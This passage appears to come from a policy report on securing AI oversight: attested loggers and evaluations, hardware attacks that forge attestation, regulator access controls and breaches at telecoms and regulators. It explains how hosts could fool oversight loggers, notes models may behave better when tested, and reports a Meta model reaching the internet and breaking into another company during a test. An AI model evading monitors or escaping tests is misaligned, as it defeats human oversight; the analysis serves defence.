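4. Release of keys. If the hashes match, the regulator sends the logger the secret key it needs for signing records. An altered logger never gets the key, so it cannot produce valid signatures.

A successful attestation check shows that the approved program started on a genuine chip, but not that the program receives every event or works properly. Jing's log, which silently lost records when several programs wrote at once, could have passed every check.

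#### Attested evaluations

The same steps can prove that a particular test ran on a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a protocol for a developer and an assessor who do not trust each other. The developer encrypts its model so that only the protected environment can open it, and the assessor does the same with the test code and questions. The environment hashes all three, runs the test and publishes one overall score, with a signed report that ties the score to those hashes. When the developer later offers the model to the public, a user can get a similar report showing that a reply came from the model that was tested.

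The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on them. This arrangement would give the European Commission an alternative to switching off a provider's logging during an evaluation.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on a small model, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It worked but was slow. The protected environment ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics processor. At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure is a 21.7-fold increase, which matches the cost of ordinary processors without the protected environment.

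Memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model, which reduced the share of general knowledge questions it answered correctly from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. An assessor who tests the compressed version therefore learns only roughly how the original behaves. The researchers expected protected graphics processors to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, but at the time these processors could not protect a model spread over several chips.

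Newer hardware has removed that limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between the main processor and several graphics processors, and attests to all of them together. Attested evaluations are therefore becoming more practical, although the signed report still cannot show whether the model detected the test and behaved better than usual.

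### Attacks by someone who holds the machine

Intel and AMD gave up some security so that they could encrypt the large memories of modern servers without slowing them down. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, and the processor cannot check whether the encrypted data it reads back is current. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply exploit this kind of encryption by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket.

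Three attacks appeared that autumn:

- Battering RAM redirected memory addresses to reach protected data on Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, put the cost of the board below 50 euros.
- WireTap listened to the memory traffic of a server running SGX. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the second-hand parts cost less than $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.
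- TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the newer type of server memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, again spent under $1,000, where an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000.

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. The researchers extracted keys from fully patched Intel machines, which let them sign false reports for software running without protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran AI software unprotected while it appeared to be protected.

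The manufacturers replied that they had never promised their products would stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said of the first two attacks that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when an attacker has physical access. Intel kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix current processors with an update because the weakness is in the encryption circuitry.

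#### The attacks of 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer with $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes. It silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the old data stays in memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that the attacker must also control the server's software, as a host normally does. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own program and gave it the measurement of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement, even in TDX's stronger optional mode.

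XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that interferes with the processor's security checks at start-up and doesn't require opening the server. It needs control of the server's basic software and a device such as a graphics card, both of which a host already has. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, and in a second test made a malicious program's reports describe a harmless one. A dishonest developer would want to do the same with an altered logger. The team tested one processor model.

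AMD treats Mior as a flaw to repair and planned to send server makers the necessary firmware in December. A regulator can refuse reports from machines that lack the fix, provided it can trust each report's description of the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) weakens that assumption for Milan, an older generation of AMD processors. The paper describes using software alone to extract the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can presumably sign any report in the chip's name.

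### Why possession by the host matters so much

Intel advises anyone relying on a protected machine to find out who controls it physically. In ordinary cloud computing, that is usually a cloud company that shares the customer's interest in security. A bank that rents servers worries about a rogue technician or an intruder, and the cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. In AI oversight, the developer being monitored often controls the machine. A regulator who follows Intel's advice would have to treat attestation from the developer's own building as weak evidence that the developer hasn't tampered with the machine.

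The prices of the interposers also matter little here. A company with 10,000 AI processors can afford a $159 circuit board, buy identical servers to practise on, and employ people who can repeat published research. It could even extract a key from a processor elsewhere and use it to sign reports for machines the regulator has never seen.

Keeping a list of approved chips makes that last trick harder. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation holding a machine sign a certificate for the processor's unique identity number. The regulator would accept a report only if the number in it matched a certificate. Checking the certificate added about five milliseconds. This check would also help against an attack described in *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026), in which the attacker lets a client verify a genuine server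 and then diverts the connection to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to a connection, and none prevented this attack.

Sakurai assumes, however, that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. If the organisation is the AI developer, the certificate proves only that the machine is held by the party under suspicion. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes how to attest to the properties of large AI models, also excludes physical attacks. Both proposals would be much more useful if an independent data centre or the regulator held the machines.

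Attestation is still useful on the developer's premises. An AI agent or a remote intruder cannot fit a circuit board to a server. A lone engineer might manage it, but would need to get past colleagues and cameras. A fully updated protected logger is a substantial obstacle to all three.

### Monitoring hardware for AI data centres

Proposals for AI data centres range from assembling existing parts to redesigning the chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors could check a sample of chips against the developer's account of the training. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, proposed by James Petrie and colleagues in 2025, would add a secure processor to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor could enforce rules as well as record what happened.

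| Equipment | What it could show | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed recorder at the developer's gateway or network edge | Commands and connections that pass through it | Ready for trials; the parts are in use elsewhere | Activity that takes another route |
| Attested evaluation on machines in independent hands | That an approved test ran on a particular model | Prototype with a small model; suitable chips are on sale | The developer must let its encrypted weights leave the building |
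| Attested logger on the developer's own servers | That the approved logger started | The parts exist | The host can forge the report |
| Chips that save snapshots of weights | Whether training matched the developer's account | Research proposal | Needs changes to chip software and a way to check snapshots confidentially |
| Sealed AI chips that enforce rules | Whether a chip's use stayed within agreed limits | Early design | Needs new hardware, and complicates every repair |

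The sealed recorder is the best place to start because little equipment needs sealing. If each server holds eight processors, the hypothetical developer has 1,250 servers, and engineers will open some of them every week. Software like Agent Flight Recorder needs so little processor time that two or three machines in a locked, sealed rack could record everything with ample spare capacity, and the host would have few reasons to open the rack.

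Those machines could also run the approved logger in a trusted execution environment, so that an attacker would have to get through the enclosure unnoticed before fitting an interposer. To reassure the host, the recorder could send out only top hashes and keep the records on site until an inspection. The regulator and the host could then each fit a lock to the rack, so that neither could open it alone. When a disk fails, both would have to send someone, and the regulator would need staff close enough to come the same day.

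## The regulator's access as an entry point for attackers

A jointly locked rack is secure only while the regulator keeps control of its key. Anyone who steals officials' credentials or takes over the equipment they use can get in the same way they do. Phone companies have dealt with this problem for decades, because many countries require them to build in a way for the police to intercept calls.

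### Intruders in the telephone network

In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007, *The Athens Affair*). Vodafone's exchanges, the computers that route calls, came from Ericsson. Ericsson's interception product included a function that copied calls inside the exchange and a separate management program for setting up and tracking taps. A software update in 2003 had installed the copying function, but Vodafone had not bought the management program. The intruders planted software that switched on the copying function and sent the copies to prepaid phones. Vodafone's staff had no list of authorised taps to compare with what the exchanges were doing.

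The tapping was discovered in early 2005 because an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone removed the software before the police could use it to trace anyone. Other evidence was lost because the exchanges kept their activity logs for only five days, to leave disk space for billing data, and Vodafone destroyed its visitor books under a six-month retention rule.

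The copying function was especially dangerous because it existed without the program meant to control it. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it installed a regulator's access route now and added session records only in a later release.

Much less is public about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. The group's break-ins at American phone and internet companies became public in September 2024. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, reported that the group had broken into at least eight companies in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

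In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The intruders had also copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that they had access, perhaps for months, to the systems carriers use for wiretaps. The official confirmation is narrower than that report and does not establish that anyone got in through an interception system or used one to listen to calls.

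The theft of wiretap requests would be serious even if nobody listened to a call, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which of its people are under investigation. A regulator's requests to an AI developer similarly reveal which incidents the regulator has noticed and, by omission, which it has not.

### A security duty that lasted ten months

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American carriers to build interception into their networks. Section 105 requires them to ensure that only authorised interception takes place. On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that this section also requires carriers to secure their networks against hackers.

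The FCC reasoned that a carrier cannot ensure that all interception is authorised if it guards only against improper requests from the police. It thought carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Failing to fix known flaws would also appear to break the law. The measures had to cover the whole company, because an intruder can reach a well-protected switch through an office computer or a supplier. The FCC also proposed rules requiring a wide range of communications companies to write and follow security plans.

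Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed the request. Under new leadership, the FCC rescinded the ruling that November and dropped the proposed rules. It considered the ruling unlawful because the earlier FCC had turned a law about wiretaps in one part of the network into a rule about managing all of it. It also noted that the earlier FCC had not invited public comment. It preferred cooperation to uniform requirements, and carriers had agreed to patch equipment faster, review access controls, close unnecessary outbound connections and share more information. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary agreements without enforcement would not stop state-sponsored hackers.

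The legal objection has some force, since the ruling stretched a short provision about interception to cover every computer a carrier owns. The practical objection is weaker, because the FCC itself says Salt Typhoon exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, the kind of problem the January ruling required carriers to fix. The FCC also describes the carriers' new measures as steps taken "where practical and commensurate with the risk", so an outsider cannot tell which measures each carrier has taken.

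Lawmakers who give an AI regulator access can avoid this dispute by writing the security duty into the provision that grants that access. They should also specify whether the duty covers only the access route or also every system from which an intruder could reach that route.

### How far the case against mandated access applies

Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists made the general argument against such access in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They were responding to American and British officials who wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages. They had several objections:

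- Guaranteed access reverses good practice. Modern messaging systems delete encryption keys after use, so someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Access for the police requires somebody to keep the keys.
- It adds complexity. Each new feature can interact with others and create flaws, and an access feature is hard to test widely if its use is secret.
- It creates concentrated targets. Whoever holds the keys attracts attackers, and one theft can expose everyone.
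- It spreads. If one government has access, others will demand it, and some of them will abuse it.

Evidence from phone switches supports the point about complexity. Susan Landau, one of the fifteen, has said that when the US National Security Agency tested switches built to comply with CALEA, it found security problems in every one.

The objection about keys mostly does not apply to AI monitoring records. A company that offers fully encrypted messaging cannot read its users' messages, so guaranteed access creates an ability that nobody had before. An AI developer can already read its own event log, so an official with a read-only account is just one more user of an existing system. But longer retention does add risk, because a developer that keeps transcripts for five years instead of six months has ten times as much data for a thief to steal.

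A wiretap also needs more secrecy than an AI regulator's access. The police have to tap a phone without the suspect noticing, and the same secrecy helped to hide the intruders in Athens. An AI regulator can usually let the developer's security staff see that a session is in progress and how much data is moving. The European Commission's power to have a provider's logging switched off removes some of the protection this visibility gives, which makes an evaluation more like a wiretap.

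The objection about concentrated targets applies most strongly to permanent accounts. Suppose each official's account has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. A regulator with five accounts then has about a 5 per cent chance of having at least one stolen, and a regulator with 200 has about an 87 per cent chance. Scheduled access reduces the risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, an account that exists for 14 days carries about 4 per cent of the risk of a permanent one.

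Each regulator with access to a developer's systems adds entry points for attackers. A developer that operates in 30 countries might have to give 30 regulators access, each with its own accounts and security standards. Regulators could reduce the number of entry points by letting one of them examine a system and share its findings, though some governments will not trust another's inspectors.

*Keys Under Doormats* is therefore a strong argument against giving regulators permanent remote access to model weights or live systems, but a much weaker one against a two-week session in which an official reads copies of records. Regulators don't need a login to receive routine reports, since the developer can send them.

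### Sorting access by risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to match kinds of access to kinds of attack. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the paper, which draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, an assessor can only send the model requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's workings, and white-box access includes the weights, architecture and training data.

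They then rate each kind of access against eight risks. A rating is high if the access is the main means of an attack that would be significantly harder without it.

| Kind of access | Example | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Asking questions; reading raw reasoning text | Bypassing safety controls |
| Reading model internals | Inspecting weights | Model theft; accidental exposure |
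| Writing to model internals | Further training; changing safety controls | Altering the model; bypassing safety controls; use of the model to cause harm; access that outlasts its purpose |
| Configuration | Reading the standing instructions given to a model | None |
| Training data | Samples and methods | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data | Test results; lists of known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
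| Tools and connections | Running code; using login tokens | Access that outlasts its purpose |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers that run the model | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its purpose |

Write access has the most high ratings because it lets an attacker change the model as well as copy it. An attacker could remove the model's safety training, or plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when it receives a particular input. Either change affects every later user, whereas tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training affects one conversation. An assessor who later tests the model may be testing the version the attacker altered.

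Assessors sometimes have a good reason to ask for write access, because a little further training can reveal abilities that a model's safety training hides. The developer can give them write access to a separate copy of the model that never goes into service. It should delete the copy when the tests end and compare hashes of the live weights taken before and after the assessment.

The framework has no row for event logs, and the closest match is evaluation data, which Hurel and colleagues rate among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk. That rating seems right for a count of safety alerts but too low for agents' transcripts, which can contain source code, customers' messages and sometimes passwords that an agent has used.

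The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They are inconsistent in places. One table links tools and login tokens to stolen credentials, but the main matrix marks that combination as not applicable.

The framework leaves out access by government regulators and law enforcement. Many of its controls would suit them, but some are clauses in a contract between a developer and an assessor, and a regulator acting under a statute may have no such contract. A regulator with access to several developers is also a more attractive target than most research groups. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops. RUSI states that the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views, but companies that would have to grant the access have an interest in how dangerous it appears. This is a reason to treat the severity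 ratings with more caution than the recommended controls, most of which are ordinary security practice.

### Stolen keys and forgotten accounts

The theft of an assessor's credentials and access that stays open after the work has finished make all the other risks worse. Hurel and colleagues illustrate credential theft with a case from August 2025. Thieves stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. The tokens gave the thieves the access that the companies had granted to Drift, and they used it to copy large volumes of data.

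The recommended controls against stolen credentials include hardware security keys, least privilege, monitoring for unusual activity, and a check of the assessor's own security before it receives access. For lingering access, they include automatic expiry, a checklist for when someone leaves, and searches for dormant accounts. The developer is responsible for the technical measures and shares responsibility for the rest with the assessor.

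An attacker has already stolen credentials from an assessor. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to be protected by a Google login (METR, 2026). The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal its API key and set up another way to get back in. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by looking through newly registered websites, perhaps in Certificate Transparency logs.

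Nobody noticed the theft sooner because the unauthorised use looked like METR's normal work. METR often runs very large tests and is used to odd error messages. The developer had given it free access, so METR received no bill, and the key had no spending limit. Least privilege prevented much greater harm, because the key gave access only to public models and the researcher had no access to confidential material.

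Read-only access protects records from tampering but does little to keep them confidential. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a read-only search tool with a bug that could have given outsiders access to a database of unpublished test results, including some from confidential models that were there by mistake. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it.

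METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones, shortened the life of its credentials and started monitoring keys for unusual use. It deserves credit for publishing the details, because other assessors probably have similar weaknesses and can now look for them.

### The terms for embedded assessors

Assessors who work at a developer's site can use the developer's equipment, so they need fewer credentials on their own systems. Charnock and colleagues regard stronger physical security as one of the main benefits of on-site work, but acknowledge that assessors will come across secrets unrelated to their task. Their remedies include supervision, separate work areas, limits on what assessors can take away, background checks and a waiting period before an assessor can take certain other jobs.

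The 2026 arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI use some of the same protections but differ in how much they let assessors see. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the rules on publication. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Transluce gives the fullest account of the terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

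| Term | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with no fixed end | Apollo Research has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
| Equipment | Anthropic's laptops and offices | A secure on-site environment; Transluce uses OpenAI's devices |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff have | An agreed scope for each assessor; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
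| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Openness about limits | METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified | Apollo Research and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their work |

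OpenAI's terms are safer if the only concern is theft. A thief who took over a Transluce account would find a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, and the account should be useless after six weeks. The same restrictions limit what Transluce can discover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, which will be a better test of the promise.

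Working on the company's equipment is probably the most useful protection in both arrangements. If METR's team keeps its Anthropic work on Anthropic's laptops, someone who breaks into METR will not find credentials for Anthropic's systems. But a company can usually see what people open on its own machines, so Anthropic may learn what METR is investigating before METR is ready to ask about it.

Some outside assessors test models on their own machines, so the developer depends on the security of those machines. During a test in 2026, one of Meta's models got onto the internet and broke into another company. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the independent firm running the test. A developer should therefore be able to require an assessor to show, before receiving the model, that the test machines cannot reach the internet, and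 it is reasonable to ask the same of the developer's own test team.

### One login, from request to expiry

Suppose that a regulator is investigating the safety alert that took a week to reach a manager at the hypothetical developer. An official needs to read the agents' transcripts and the permission changes from the first 14 days of March. A well-protected login would work as follows:

1. Approval. The official signs a request that names the records, the dates and the legal basis. A second official from a different team approves it. The developer checks both signatures and opens the account within one working day.
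2. Identity. The official logs in with a hardware key, a small device holding a secret that never leaves it. The key signs a fresh random number together with the address of the website that is asking. A fake login page has a different address, so any signature it collects will not work on the real site.
3. Scope. The account opens a review server with a read-only copy of the 14 days' records. The server has no connection to the model, its weights or the live log. The official can open up to 10,000 records a day and cannot download them in bulk.
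4. Expiry. The session ends after 15 minutes without activity, and the account closes automatically after 14 days. An extension needs a new request and two new signatures.
5. Session records. The server logs every search and every record the official opens, and sends the entries to the regulator and the developer as they occur.

The two approvals are meant to stop one corrupt official, or a thief with one official's credentials, from acting alone. Both come from the regulator because using the developer's consent as the second approval would offer the same protection but give the monitored party a veto. At this stage, the developer only confirms that the request is genuine.

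The daily limit matters if the other controls fail. The developer produces 140 million records in 14 days. A thief who controlled the account for as long as it existed could open 140,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. The thief could still do harm by searching for the most valuable records first, but could not copy the whole log.

Expiry protects less when the thief still has access to the machine that receives new credentials. METR's attacker had a second way into the researcher's server and could have taken a replacement key from it. A hardware key prevents this because there is no file to copy, and it can require a physical touch before each login. Malicious software on the official's laptop could still use a session that is already open, so the official should have a separate laptop for this work and not use it for email.

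The developer needs session records to catch a thief but should not learn what the official suspects. The European Commission's power to switch logging off raises the same conflict, and a similar compromise works here. The regulator gets the complete session record, while the developer gets only the account name, the times and the number of records opened. The developer also holds an encrypted copy of the full list of records, which an independent body can open in a dispute. Both sides sign its hash when the session ends, so that neither can change the record later, for instance if a transcript appears in a newspaper.

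This division fails if the developer runs the review server, because the developer can then watch the searches as they happen. The regulator or an independent data centre should run the server instead. If that is impossible, the official can request more than the inquiry needs, such as every agent's transcripts instead of one agent's, to make it harder to guess what the official is investigating. This is a poorer solution because broader requests expose more data to theft.

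Emergencies need a faster procedure for opening accounts. If an AI agent is attacking a hospital at night, two on-call officials should be able to open an account at once, with an immediate alert to senior staff at both organisations. Routine use of the emergency procedure would undermine the ordinary one, so someone should review each use the next day.

### Security as a pretext for refusing access

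A developer could use any of these controls as an excuse to delay or refuse access, by taking three weeks to check a signature, finding fault with every laptop, or declaring a transcript too sensitive for any outsider. Hurel and colleagues report that developers' caution has limited the tests that independent researchers can run, and that some large companies have allowed almost no outside access to unreleased models. They also note that "sufficient access" has no agreed definition, which makes it easy for a developer to claim that it has provided enough.

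Brundage and colleagues (2026) respond to this problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, security affects how an auditor sees the information, and a developer that withholds it has not had a full audit. The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. With published levels, a developer could keep its records closed for security reasons, but it could not then advertise the level of assurance that those records would have supported.

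This approach works best where customers, insurers or the law demand a high level. A developer under no such pressure could accept a low level and carry on. The danger a developer cites when refusing access may also be real, as METR's stolen key shows, so an assessor cannot treat every refusal as evasion.

Comparing the assessor's access with that of the developer's own staff helps to separate the two. If 400 employees and an outside contractor can open a set of transcripts on ordinary company laptops, an assessor with the same laptop and background check adds little risk. To refuse access, the developer would need a reason specific to the assessor, such as a conflict of interest. If only six employees can see the material, and only in a locked room, the developer has a better case for refusing a remote login, but it can let the assessor view the material in that room.

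A developer that refuses a request should therefore identify the danger and propose a safer way to get the same information, by a fixed deadline. For example, it might offer on-site reading instead of a download, or a test in a protected environment instead of direct access to weights. The assessor can then judge whether the alternative answers the original question. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If several assessors did this, a pattern of convenient refusals would be easier to see.

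Someone also has to settle the disputes that remain. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still belongs to the organisation under assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a government body should eventually hear serious concerns that a company's own procedures fail to resolve. If the regulator has statutory powers, a court would normally hear these disputes. The court would need technical advisers, and it would need a quick procedure because a model may be out of date before an ordinary case ends.

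## Breaches of the regulator's own systems

Limits on an official's login protect records only while they stay with the developer. Once copies leave, their safety depends on the regulator's own email, archives and contractors. In 2025, US bank supervisors discovered a serious breach of their own systems.

### The breach at the OCC

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reports that intruders got into an administrator's account in the OCC's email system in May 2023. They could read about 103 mailboxes, including those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors, and had access to roughly 150,000 emails by the time the OCC shut them out in February 2025. Tech Monitor dates the start of the breach to June 2023. Nobody has publicly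 identified the intruders.

The intruders used a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Such accounts are easy to forget because no employee regularly logs in to them. The OCC (2025) later told bank chief executives that this one had administrative privileges. It also lacked multi-factor login, according to Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). A contractor managed the email system.

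The OCC did not find the intruders itself, and it took two months to write to the banks:

- 11 February 2025: A Microsoft security team warned the OCC that a service account was interacting strangely with staff mailboxes.
- 12 February: The OCC confirmed the intrusion and disabled the account.
- 26 February: In its first public notice, the OCC mentioned "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no sign of any impact on the financial sector.
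- 8 April: The OCC told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.
- 14 April: The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, wrote to the banks' chief executives.

Many banks first heard of the breach from the press in April, according to Sagalow (2025). When Hood wrote to them, the OCC knew which messages the intruders had opened, because it had email logs going back to 2022, but it was still working out what was in them. At two minutes per email, 150,000 emails take 5,000 hours to read, or about three months for a team of ten. A regulator that waits until it has read everything before warning anyone will be late.

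The OCC also had dedicated systems for exchanging files with banks, called BankNet and Large File Transfer. It asked outside investigators to check both, and by mid-April they had found no sign that the intruders had moved beyond email. But supervisors discuss banks by email and attach documents to their messages, so sensitive material had collected in mailboxes anyway. An AI regulator could build a secure archive and still have the same problem if its officials email each other extracts from agents' transcripts.

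### Banks stop sending files

JPMorgan Chase and BNY paused electronic sharing with the OCC within days of the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). They were worried about the security of their own networks. Banking Dive reports that Bank of America also paused sharing, but that Citi continued as before because it did not send classified information by email. These accounts, which rely on unnamed sources, describe a pause in electronic sharing, not a refusal of supervision. Banks could still show examiners documents in person or deliver them on paper or a flash drive, though this is slower.

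The OCC's loss of confidentiality therefore also reduced availability, because the breach made it harder for the OCC to get information. Carleton Goss, a former OCC lawyer quoted by Sagalow, thought the banks' caution was reasonable, since they also owe confidentiality to other parties. This reaction is a greater risk for AI regulators than for bank supervisors. A bank has to satisfy its examiners eventually, but much of what AI developers share today is voluntary, and a developer could cite a breach as grounds for ending the arrangement.

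#### The regulators' new promise

In July 2026 the three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC (which insures bank deposits) and the OCC, responded with their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). A bank may now identify documents as highly sensitive, such as network diagrams, detailed security test results and descriptions of specific weaknesses. Examiners then decide whether to read them on site, view them on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version. They can still take a full copy if they need one for the supervisory record and their superiors approve.

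The regulators also promised to tell affected banks about a material compromise within 72 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts this promise, made in a memo that nobody can enforce, with the binding rule that requires banks to report serious breaches within 36 hours.

When the 72 hours start is a bigger weakness than how long they last. They begin only once the agency has reason to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The OCC was still working out which banks were affected on 14 April 2025, two months after it discovered the intrusion, so it could have kept the new promise without telling the banks any sooner. An AI regulator should start the clock at the first reasonable suspicion and warn every developer whose records might be involved, which would take only a few phone calls because there are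 only a handful of frontier developers.

Bank lobby groups welcomed the statement. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI) said it reduced avoidable risk without weakening supervision. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) and other groups suggested further steps, including giving access only to examiners with a demonstrable need to know and supplying summaries or aggregated data. The first step applies the standard principle of least privilege. Summaries are riskier because the company under examination writes them, and an examiner who sees only the summary cannot tell what it omits.

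### What inspectors found at other US regulators

The OCC is covered by the Treasury's inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The financial oversight work that the inspector general's office lists in CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026) includes no audit of the email breach, though an audit of the OCC's readiness for crises is in progress. Hood blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and referred to missed internal findings, which suggests that someone had noticed at least part of the problem earlier.

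The Federal Reserve's inspector general found a related weakness in OASIS, the platform where examiners record their supervision of the largest financial institutions. Users could see more sensitive information than their assignments appeared to justify, contrary to the Fed's own policy. Someone who took over one examiner's account might therefore have learned about banks that examiner had no role in supervising. In September 2026 the inspector general also reported weaknesses in how the Fed identifies and resolves security incidents, according to *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight* (Volkova, 2026).

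The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and lets other agencies use them, in some cases in bulk. Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) found that FinCEN had neither documented those agencies' need for bulk access nor periodically rechecked it. Several agencies had no signed agreement on the use of the data. FinCEN accepted all 14 recommendations.

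In November, an intruder got into what FinCEN called a limited subset of its systems. Otto (2026) reports in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* that FinCEN took some systems offline and had not said whether anyone took or altered data. Greig (2026) reports in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that investigators had found no evidence of a breach of the main databases. No public information links the intrusion to the weaknesses identified in the audit.

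At a House hearing a week later, OCC head Jonathan Gould said the agency had hired a new chief information security officer and a new technology chief from the banking sector, and was examining its public-facing portals especially closely (Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The portals deserve attention, but the 2025 intruders got in through an internal administrative account.

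### The European Commission's two breaches

The European Commission, which enforces much of the AI Act, had two breaches in early 2026. In one, it found traces on 30 January of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. Computing's *European Commission breached* reports that the response contained the incident within nine hours and that investigators detected no compromised devices, though the attackers may have obtained some staff names and mobile numbers. The Commission did not say how they got in. *Dutch agencies hit by Ivanti EPMM exploit exposing employee contact data* (Paganini, 2026) reports that, in the same period, attackers used newly disclosed flaws in Ivanti's device management software against the Dutch data protection authority.

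A list of names and phone numbers reveals less than 150,000 emails, but it would help someone phone a developer's compliance team, pose as a real official and ask for a document. Developers should call the official back on a number they already hold before they send anything.

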